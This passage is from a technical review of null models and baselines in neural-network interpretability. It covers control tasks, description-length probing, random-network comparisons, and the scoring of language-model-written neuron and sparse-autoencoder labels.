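Rubinov demonstrates this on an artificial network of connected brain regions. The proposed discovery is a "controllable core", a group of regions that need little stimulation to become active. Its strength is 3.02, in arbitrary units. The weak null uses random networks that keep each region's number of connections, and the strong null also keeps the known clusters of closely connected regions.

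| Null | Median strength of the core | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps number of connections | 2.72 | 2.62–2.88 | below 0.01 |
| Also keeps known clusters | 3.00 | 2.87–3.12 | 0.36 |

The core is real in the sense that it is stronger than in a typical network with the same number of connections per region. But the known clusters already account for it. The usual shuffle test for grid cells, described earlier, has a similar weakness.

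Rubinov read 235 articles from ten journals and found that 61% used a network model of the brain. Of these, 56% accepted an idea without testing it against existing knowledge that probably explained it. Extrapolating to a decade of publications gives more than 3,000 such studies. Rubinov calls this a rough estimate, and it depends on one person's judgement of what was already known.

Held-out data cannot fix this problem, because known clusters will appear in the new data too. Researchers may disagree about which facts the null should keep. One objection is that a null containing everything known would be so hard to beat that it would stifle discovery. Rubinov answers that discoveries should become harder as knowledge grows, and that failing to beat a strong null is a useful result.

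## Probes tested against random labels and random networks

Researchers score a probe on examples it did not see in training. This removes most of the circularity, but they still need a chance level to compare the score with. The accuracy from guessing the most common label is usually far too low for this purpose, because activations preserve much of the input text. This became clear in work on part-of-speech probes, which label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on.

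### Random labels for words

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can tell which word it is reading can learn from the training examples that "dog" is a noun, then label "dog" correctly in new sentences even if the model has computed nothing about grammar. Shuffling the labels across individual occurrences of words would not reveal this, because it also breaks the link between a word and its usual label.

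*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a null called a control task, which gives each distinct word one random label wherever it occurs. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test data is labelled an adverb. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Control-task selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

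They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in its context with 1,024 numbers, and a set of 45 part-of-speech labels. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Control-task selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
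| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 neurons gives the probe over a million weights, while the linear probe has about 46,000. The extra weights add 0.1 points of accuracy on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones, so they are used almost entirely to memorise. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not fix this. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the larger probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones.

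### The ranking of layers

Earlier studies had found that parts of speech were slightly easier to predict from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with a linear probe and also tested a network that kept ELMo's word embeddings (its context-free word vectors) but had untrained layers above them.

| Source of activations | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Control-task selectivity |
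|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| First trained layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second trained layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer are the most accurate, and probes on the second are barely more accurate than probes on an untrained network. However, the second layer clearly has the highest control-task selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is harder to read from the second.

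That is plausible, but the second layer's lead comes entirely from a 6.0-point drop in accuracy on the random labels. Accuracy on the real labels also drops, by 0.6 points. A layer could raise its control-task selectivity just by discarding word identity, without representing grammar any better. Selectivity is therefore a poor way to rank layers, though it is useful for detecting that a probe can memorise.

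The table also undermines the idea that only the probe can learn the control task, since the same linear probe scores between 65.2% and 75.7% depending on its input. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this idea directly and found that control-task accuracy fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random model. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

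### The information was already in the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A language model computes its activations from the sentence by a fixed rule. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, and so do those of a random network that gives every sentence different activations. On this view, researchers don't need an experiment to learn whether the information is there.

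They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, because learning individual words is a large part of knowing a language. In the control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so a lookup table is the best possible solution, which makes the task a poor imitation of grammar.

Instead, they would use the most accurate probe available and measure how much more information the activations give than the word alone. They compared a multilingual version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. The English labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe's remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT's activations and 0.39 bits with fastText, so context added 0.16 bits of information.

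BERT was ahead in only five of 11 languages, and by less than 9% of the labels' entropy. In Turkish it was behind by 0.13 bits. For labels that describe the grammatical relation between two words, which depend more on context, it was ahead in all 11 languages, by up to 12%.

The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word. The Turkish result must therefore be an estimation error. A plug-in estimate would not produce this error.

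### Why the bias changes sign

Let $H(T|R)$ be the entropy of the labels that remains once the activations are known. A probe gives its own probabilities $q$ instead of the true ones $p$, and its average cost in bits on new examples, the cross-entropy, is

$$H_q(T|R)=H(T|R)+\mathbb{E}\left[D(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

The last term is the divergence that appeared in Paninski's identity for plug-in entropy, and it is never negative. It made the plug-in estimate of entropy too low because that estimate uses the same data to fit the probabilities and to score them. Here it makes the estimate of the remaining entropy too high, so the estimated information is too low.

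The simulated neuron from the section on spike counts shows both errors. Its ten spike counts are unrelated to the two stimuli, so the true information is zero. Suppose a probe is trained on eight trials with each count, $k$ of which had the first stimulus, and estimates the probability of that stimulus as $(k+1)/10$. The estimated information averages 0.09 bits when the probe is scored on the same trials and −0.07 bits when it is scored on new ones.

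Held-out accuracy also gives a lower bound on how much information the representation contains about the label. If a probe predicts 45 labels with 97.2% accuracy, then by Fano's inequality at most 0.34 bits of uncertainty about the label remain. A more accurate probe might lower that figure.

This protection holds only for a probe chosen before anyone looks at the test data, so a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best test score reintroduces selection bias. Pimentel and colleagues avoided this by training 50 probes for each estimate and choosing one on separate validation data before scoring it on the test set. The protection also doesn't extend to comparisons, because subtracting one lower bound from another can overestimate or underestimate the true difference. In Turkish, the BERT probe probably fell further short of its optimum than the fastText probe did. The same problem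 affects any comparison between a probe and a baseline.

### Guaranteed lower bounds

A probe's test score also varies by chance, so a researcher might want a lower bound that holds with high confidence. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on all such bounds. Take any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution and returns a value no higher than the true information at least 99% of the time. With $N$ samples, at least 50, that value will exceed

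$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

with a probability of at most 4%. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

The proof uses the birthday argument. If $N$ samples are all different, they may come from an infinite list, or from a finite list of a few times $N^2$ items, which is long enough to make repeats unlikely. The sample does not show which list it came from, so a guaranteed bound must hold for the finite one. The entropy of that list is at most about $2\ln N$ plus a constant, and information cannot exceed entropy.

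The limit doesn't matter for parts of speech, because 45 labels can carry at most 3.8 nats and even 50 samples allow a bound of up to 12.8 nats. But certifying 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion samples, so nobody can give this kind of guarantee for a claim that an activation retains hundreds of bits about its text.

### Information that a probe can use

Most researchers who use probes do not really want to know whether the information is present. They want to know whether the model has put it in a convenient form. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this idea precise. An intercepted message in code has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is useless to a reader who cannot decode it. The paper therefore fixes a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted readers, such as all linear probes, and defines

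$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\,|\,\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\,|\,X)$$

where the two terms are the lowest cross-entropy that any reader in the family can reach without $X$ and with it. If every reader is allowed, this is ordinary mutual information.

Processing cannot create information, but it can make existing information more usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) compares this to the way a classifier learns more easily from embeddings than from short strings of words. Processing can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a representation can hold a lot of information about a concept but encode it so nonlinearly that a linear probe can extract very little of it.

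This answers the objection from Pimentel and colleagues, who had themselves asked for a rigorous account of how easily information can be extracted. But the claim "this layer encodes parts of speech" is now incomplete unless it names the family of readers the researcher chose, for example by adding "for a linear reader".

### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) allows a large probe but includes the effort of training it in the score. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% without using a model. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, where a label to which the probe gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on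 everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the labels are easy to learn from the activations, the probe improves early and the total number of bits stays low.

They applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, with a probe that had two hidden layers.

| Part of ELMo | Accuracy, real / random labels | Description length, real / random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 kilobits |
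| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 kilobits |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate with random labels than with real ones, but the random labels have a far longer description length, the number of bits needed to send them. Random labels gave higher accuracy in eight of ten probe designs but a shorter description length in none of them.

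Description length also ranked the layers more consistently than accuracy did. The first layer was better by description length every time, but its accuracy was higher than the second layer's with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% against 97.48%). The test set has 56,684 words, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points even if the words are independent, and these gaps are close to noise.

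That contradicts the ranking by control-task selectivity, but the two methods measure different things. Description length measures how easily a probe learns the real labels, while control-task selectivity also increases when a layer makes words harder to recognise.

### One random network

Random labels show what a probe can memorise. To test what the model gained from training, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, probes reached 97.8% accuracy on the first trained layer, 95.7% on the same layer with random weights, and 91.3% on the embeddings alone.

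Random layers help because they mix in information about neighbouring words. A probe can learn that a word after "the" is probably a noun or an adjective, whether or not the model encodes this. The description length was 462 kilobits for the embeddings, 294 for the random layer and 192 for the trained one, so random mixing alone accounts for 62% of the reduction from the embeddings to the trained layer.

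The trained network usually needed fewer bits, but not for coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) when description length was computed a second way. That method gave 56.8 kilobits for the trained network's second layer and 54.3 for the random network's. The method with Alice and Bob gave 55 and 65, so the choice of method can determine which network looks better.

### Many random networks

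A single random network cannot show how much scores vary between random networks. The test by Méloux and colleagues, described in the first section, avoids this problem by using many copies with random weights. The first version of their paper, from December 2025, used 20 copies per experiment, and a November 2026 revision used 100.

The first experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe to predict whether the sentence was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies of BERT. A random network gives each word an arbitrary but consistent code, so the average still contains some information about which words are in the sentence, and words like "awful" are often enough to predict the sentiment.

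The second experiment tested probes for parts of speech in 500 sentences. Probes on most layers were more accurate than always guessing the most common label, but only those on the middle layers were more accurate than probes on the random copies. Earlier studies had also found that part-of-speech accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

In the third experiment, the team predicted the latitude and longitude of places around the world from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the places' names. They compared the trained model with copies that kept its embeddings but had random weights in the layers above, so the null included whatever the embeddings encode about geography. The share of variance explained, $R^2$, was 0.45 for the embeddings and fell to 0.38 by the last layer of the random copies. (The first version gave 0.12 for the embeddings, which cannot be right,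 since it also described the change to 0.38 as a decrease.) The trained model's late layers did better than the copies by about 25 standard deviations.

Like the z-scores of place cells, that figure is a poor measure of the size of the difference. The copies' scores are nearly identical, so even a small improvement is many standard deviations from their mean.

### What the test can detect

With 20 copies, the lowest p-value a layer can get is 0.048, when it beats every copy. BERT has 13 layers if the embeddings count as one, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.05/13, or 0.0038, which no layer could reach. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could accept a layer only if all 13 layers beat every copy.

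With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. That is still too large to pass the Bonferroni correction, which requires at least 259 copies, but layers can now pass Benjamini–Hochberg if at least three of them beat every copy.

A better solution is to standardise the scores within each layer, then compare the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each copy. This replaces 13 tests with one and includes the search over layers in the null distribution. Twenty copies are then just enough for a significant result at the 0.05 level.

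With 13 layers each tested at the 0.05 level and no correction, about 0.65 layers would be expected to pass by chance. The middle layers' success on parts of speech is probably real anyway, because several neighbouring layers passed, and they did so where earlier work would predict it.

The negative result for sentiment is much weaker evidence. If the copies' scores follow a normal distribution, a trained layer two standard deviations above their average beats all 20 only 63% of the time. With 100 copies, the test allows up to four to do as well as the trained layer, and the same layer passes about 92% of the time. Each probe also trained on only 900 sentences, while BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so much of what it learned was noise. A larger dataset could favour the trained network, and the effect grew towards the later layers. The experiment does show that the probes' success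 against random guessing was no evidence that training had taught BERT about sentiment.

### What the text gives away

A random network is only one way of asking what a model adds. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probes with a simpler baseline, a predictor that reads only a crude description of the input, such as which short strings of letters it contains. Garg calls this predictor's score the floor, and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. The normalised score is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

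$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg applied this to four well-known findings. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Meta's Llama-2 models represent the coordinates of places. The spelling of the names alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.46 for those in the United States, but the published probes recover 63–77% of what remains, so this finding holds up. The table gives several others, with the ceiling set at 1.

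| Concept | Score from a simple description | Score of the published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location within New York City ($R^2$) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Othello squares: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 (linear) |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 (linear) |
| Truth, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| User's age, gender, education and social status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

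The Othello results come from a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. The floor predictor uses who placed each disc but ignores flips. The linear probe for black and white does worse than this predictor. When the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is, the probe recovers 92% of the gap, so the network seems to track flips.

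In the datasets that compare numbers, wording alone predicts the answer with 97–99% accuracy, so a truth probe's high score there means little. But probes trained on those datasets also work on translations, where the wording cues learned from numbers don't help.

The text explains nearly all of the probe results for user attributes. But people or models playing a role wrote the conversations to reveal those attributes, so we can't tell from this data whether the model also represents them.

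A small model could easily beat its random copies and still fall short of a predictor that reads only the spelling of place names. The place names in the Pythia experiment come from the same dataset as Garg's, and Garg's spelling-only floor of 0.61 is well above the 0.45 that Méloux and colleagues found for Pythia's embeddings. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Garg's predictor could use nonlinear methods and Méloux and colleagues' could not.

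The floor also depends on how powerful the simple predictor is. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that a good enough predictor working from the text would reach the ceiling, leaving no gap. Garg therefore recommends stating the baseline before looking at the probe's score, and reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines when no single choice is obvious.

Comparing probe scores across datasets can mislead if researchers ignore the ceiling. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies, then changed how noisy the studies were. The probe's $R^2$ for a key intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the data had become less informative. The probe recovered 78% of the gap before the change and 82% after it, so the network used the data about as well as before.

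### Shuffled labels in recent studies

Other probe studies from 2026 use shuffled labels, which test the weaker claim that activations and concept are related at all. Shuffling is most useful when examples are scarce. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had 100 prompts and 8,192 activations for each, so a probe could fit any labels perfectly. The study used nested cross-validation, with an outer loop to score the probe and an inner loop to choose its settings. It then repeated the whole procedure 200 times for each layer it examined, reshuffling the labels each time. The smallest possible p-value is 1/201, which is low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction over ten layers.

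A formula for the null distribution can underestimate how much probe scores vary by chance. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) ran its complete procedure on pure noise and found that cross-validation made the scores vary more than its theory predicted, so it multiplied the theoretical standard deviation by 1.4. If that factor is right, an uncorrected test at the 5% level would have given false positives about 12% of the time.

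Shuffling labels can also give a null that is too easy to beat. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) trains a probe on shuffled labels and tests it on the real ones, to address the concern that a flexible enough probe could fit any target. But a probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that carries over to new examples, so it will fail however flexible it is. Held-out data had already ruled out that kind of fitting. A control task or a random network would be a stricter check.

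*Represented but misread* (2026) combines several of these baselines. It tests whether activations reveal a text's authorship and holds out whole groups of texts from the same source, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising the source. It shuffles labels only within those groups and compares the probe with predictors that use letter strings, word strings, simple statistics such as sentence length, and the average of the model's input embeddings.

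*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) adds a minimum effect size. A probe has to beat shuffled-label probes in a corrected significance test and also be at least 5 percentage points more accurate. The significance test is the weaker requirement because it treats repeated runs on overlapping sentences as independent, and more runs would make almost any difference significant. The researchers based the 5-point margin on probes applied just before the word that decides whether each sentence is grammatical, when the model's input does not yet determine the answer. These probes scored between 2.62 points below the null and 1.65 points above it, so the margin is well outside the range the method produces when there is no grammaticality information to detect.

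## Neuron labels written from the most activating texts

Researchers can start from a unit and look for its concept, rather than starting from a concept and training a probe to predict it from activations. They run a large collection of texts through the model, keep the few that activate the unit most, and label the unit with a description of what those texts have in common. People used to write labels by hand, but language models now write most of them. Researchers usually check a label by having a language model use it to predict the unit's activity on other texts. They call the match between predicted and real activity the auto-interpretability score.

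Several of these steps select on the outcome. The label is based only on texts that strongly activated the unit, so texts that contain the concept but don't activate it have no effect on the label. Researchers often choose some of the scoring texts for high activation too, and then tend to present the units with the best scores.

### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, whose apparent concept depended on the corpus. Among Quora questions, it responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

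To see how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT. They made sets of ten sentences, each from a single corpus. A set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or random sentences. For each set, two annotators judged whether the sentences shared a pattern, without knowing whether they were top or random sentences.

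| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons looked meaningful compared with random sentences, but no more so than random directions. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Each corpus also occupies its own region of activation space, so the group of sentences at the far end differs between corpora. The annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

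A pattern found in one corpus sometimes held in the others. The team divided each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs within a single corpus, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but for only 1.9% in all four corpora. In about five out of six of these 1.9%, the frequency changed in the same direction in every corpus. If the directions were unrelated, that would happen in only one out of eight, so a small number of these relations are probably general.

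The "neurons" in this study were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output for a sentence. These axes are not special in the sense explained in the first section, so it is unsurprising that they behaved like random directions. Neurons inside a layer may be more consistent. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to a particular next token should be less prone to the illusion, especially when their top texts come from a varied corpus. In its own data, each set of top texts came from at least two parts of the corpus, which gives only limited protection.

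### GPT-4 labels for 307,200 neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, including the activation at each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short label.

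To score the label, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activation at every token of ten other excerpts, without seeing the real activations. Five of these excerpts were again among the neuron's most activating ones, and five were random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens.

The average score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data. A correlation of 0.15 means the predictions explained about 2% of the variance in activation. Scores also fell in later layers. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the paper that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but they were fewer than 1% of the total. Each score came from only ten excerpts, so selection bias probably inflated the highest ones.

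Scoring on random texts alone would not work for neurons that are rarely active. A neuron that is active on one token in 10,000 has about a 97% chance of being inactive throughout five random excerpts. Its real activations then do not vary, so the correlation is undefined. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that if the scorer only has to say whether a unit was active, even a wrong label can seem perfect on such texts, because the right answer is always "no". Top texts solve this problem, but the neuron is active in all of them, so they rarely expose an overly broad label.

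When top and random texts are scored together, a predictor can also raise its score by knowing which texts are which. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 of these neurons, on which GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160 on average. A rule that ignored the label and predicted 1 for every token in the top five excerpts and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227. GPT-4 could not have used this rule, because it had not been told which excerpts were the top ones, but a score of about 0.2 is still weak evidence that a label identifies the right tokens.

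The labels did carry some information. Chen had a newer commercial model make the predictions, and its average score was 0.197 with the real labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The research group EleutherAI, which published an open-source labelling pipeline in 2024, gives the example of a latent that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" would be too broad, and "stop after don't" would be too narrow.

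Suppose 400 of 10,000 texts contain "stop". The latent is active in 100 of them, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop". In the table, a true positive is a text that fits the label and activates the latent. A false positive fits the label but does not activate the latent, and a false negative activates the latent but does not fit the label. Precision is the fraction of texts fitting the label that also activate the latent, and recall is the fraction of activating texts that also fit the label.

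| Label | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | Correlation, all texts | Correlation, half top texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100 | 300 | 0 | 25% | 100% | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 60% | 0.77 | 0.65 |

On all texts, the narrow label has a higher correlation than the broad one. The broad label has the higher correlation in the last column, which uses a sample where half the texts activate the latent and half are random. Only 3% of random texts contain a "stop" that does not activate the latent, so the sample includes few texts where the broad label wrongly predicts activation.

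The last column assumes that "don't stop" and "won't stop" are equally likely to be among the top texts. If the strongest activations all came from "don't stop", the narrow label would also score above 0.99 in the mixed sample, because the scoring texts would lack examples of "won't stop", just as the texts used to write the label did.

Two teams disagreed about which texts are best for writing labels, possibly because they scored the labels on different texts. Bills and colleagues, who scored labels partly on the most activating texts, got their highest scores from labels based on the top five excerpts, and adding weaker activations lowered the scores. EleutherAI, which scored labels across the whole range of activations, found that labels based only on top texts were too narrow and did worse than labels based on the whole range. In both cases, the best labels came from texts like those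 used for scoring.

### Testing the most confident labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels drawn at random from the about 1,700 labels in the GPT-2 XL data that scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the label.

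Average precision was 64% and average recall was 50%. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0, so the real labels were far better than chance.

The test counted any activation above zero as a response. This lowers recall somewhat, because labels based on the strongest activations were not written to describe weak ones. It also raises precision, because even a slight response to a word that fit the label counted as a success. Even so, the neurons did not respond to about a third of these words.

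F1 had almost no correlation with the original score among these 300 labels (−0.1). But the original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which weakens this evidence against the score because a correlation is harder to detect over such a narrow range.

The team also trained probes to predict from several neurons whether a word fit a label. Probes using the 16 neurons whose own labels were most similar to that label reached an F1 of 0.73, while probes using 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Choosing neurons by their labels therefore helped very little when a probe could combine 16 of them.

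Huang and colleagues tested for causal effects by swapping activations between prompts. If a group of neurons represents the year, then replacing their activations on "The year after 2023 is" with their activations on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". They tried this on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones on most tasks, with numbers the only exception.

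Neurons chosen by their measured activity on the relevant words had a much larger effect, although this method had the advantage of selecting them on the test inputs. Swapping a single neuron was not enough in any task tested. Redundancy could hide a single neuron's contribution, so the comparison between groups is the stronger evidence against the labels.

### Metrics that reward the wrong label

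*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics with two sanity checks. Both start from a correct record of which inputs contain a unit's concept. The missing-labels test unmarks a random half of those inputs, which imitates a neuron label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test marks random other inputs until twice as many are marked, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in each test, both for real units and for simulated ones that matched their concept perfectly.

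The table gives the results for real units in vision and language models.

| Metric | Score fell with half the labels missing | Score fell with twice as many labels | Tends to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Broad labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Broad labels |
| Correlation, half top texts | 88% | 60% | Broad labels |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Narrow labels |
| Difference in mean response | 60% | 99% | Narrow labels |
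| Area under the ROC curve | 53% | 100% | Narrow labels |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Neither |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | Neither |

Only five metrics passed: F1, correlation over all inputs, cosine similarity, and two other measures that account for both precision and recall.

The failures mostly involve rare concepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on silent ones. If a concept occurs in one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs labeled with it adds errors on only 0.1% of the silent inputs, so balanced accuracy barely changes. In the "stop" example, balanced accuracy is 98% for the broad label and 80% for the narrow one, while the area under the ROC curve, as defined in the first section, is 0.625 and 0.998 respectively. Balanced accuracy is still a sound way to test whether a unit has any relation to a concept, but a poor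 way to choose between two related labels.

Many studies have asked people whether a label fits a unit's top inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) explains that this measures only recall. The study instead has people rate inputs from the whole dataset and correlates their ratings with the unit's activity.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88 over all inputs and 0.66 when half of the inputs were those that most activated the neuron.

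### Newer ways of scoring

Most recent studies label latents instead of neurons, but the labels are still often too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turned some of its labels into text-search patterns and compared the matches with the latents' real activity. About half of these labels were almost perfect, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) discusses a dataset in which 101 latents share the label "plural nouns". It proposes testing whether a label distinguishes the texts that activate its latent from those that activate the most similar latents.

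Another way to find false positives is to write new texts that fit a label and check whether they activate the latent. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for latents, described one latent as responding to web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) found that texts written to fit this label did not activate the latent at all, and that it responded to the programming language Dart. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight latents that had auto-interpretability scores above 0.9 but did not activate on any new text. Three of them may have failed to activate because the new texts began with the words meant to activate them.

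The most activating texts also show only one end of a unit's activation range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts tend to occupy different parts of a single neuron's range, with limited overlap. Zhang and Wang therefore test labels on sets of three texts, one each with low, medium and high activation. A language model uses the label to rank the three texts by activation, and random guessing would produce the correct order one time in six.

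They tried this on 80 artificial latents, comparing each correct label with one that confused medium and high activation. Their method scored the correct label higher every time, while methods that only test whether a latent is active did so for at most 22 of the 80. On more than 600 real sparse autoencoders, the model ranked all three texts correctly about 62% of the time for the latents that contribute most to the total activation and 64% for the rest.

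Scores can also depend on accidental details of the test. In fuzzing, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the label. Chen found that in one large set of stored tests, texts with wrongly marked tokens usually had more marks than correctly marked texts. A rule that was given the number of marks to expect on the wrongly marked texts, but not the label, had a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 84% for the language models. After Chen removed this clue, the accuracy of the one original scorer available for retesting hardly changed, so that model had probably not been using it. Even so, researchers should compare a score with the best score a rule can get without the label.

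van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that such choices in the scoring procedure affected scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did. The set of top-ranked latents also changed with the corpus and with the sample of texts drawn from it, much as the apparent concepts of BERT's neurons had.

### What top texts can establish

The most activating texts show what a unit responds to most strongly, at least within one corpus. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability* that the scores from Bills and colleagues tended to agree with human preferences between labels and with a separate score based on ablation.

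There is also evidence that the pattern often extends beyond the top texts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested latents without labels by showing a person four texts that activated a latent about equally strongly and one that did not activate it, then asking which was the odd one out. People were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Language models did the same task on more examples and were still well above chance for the weakest activations. The test covered only 56 latents from a small model, and the human judges were the researchers themselves.

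Defenders can also say that scoring a label on held-out texts avoids the circularity of many brain-scan analyses. The model that writes the label never sees the scoring texts, so describing accidental features of the five texts it reads does not raise the score. But if researchers choose the scoring texts for high activation in the same corpus, the score supports only a claim about strong activations in that corpus. The score also doesn't show that training gave the unit its concept, since latents from networks with random weights can score about as well.

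In its summary, OpenAI rightly claims only that the best labels account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". This is much weaker than claiming that a neuron encodes a concept, and the difference matters when someone uses a unit as a detector. In the "stop" example, every top text for the latent contains the word "stop", but a detector based on the latent would miss 300 of the 400 texts that contain the word.

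## Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks or with random parts

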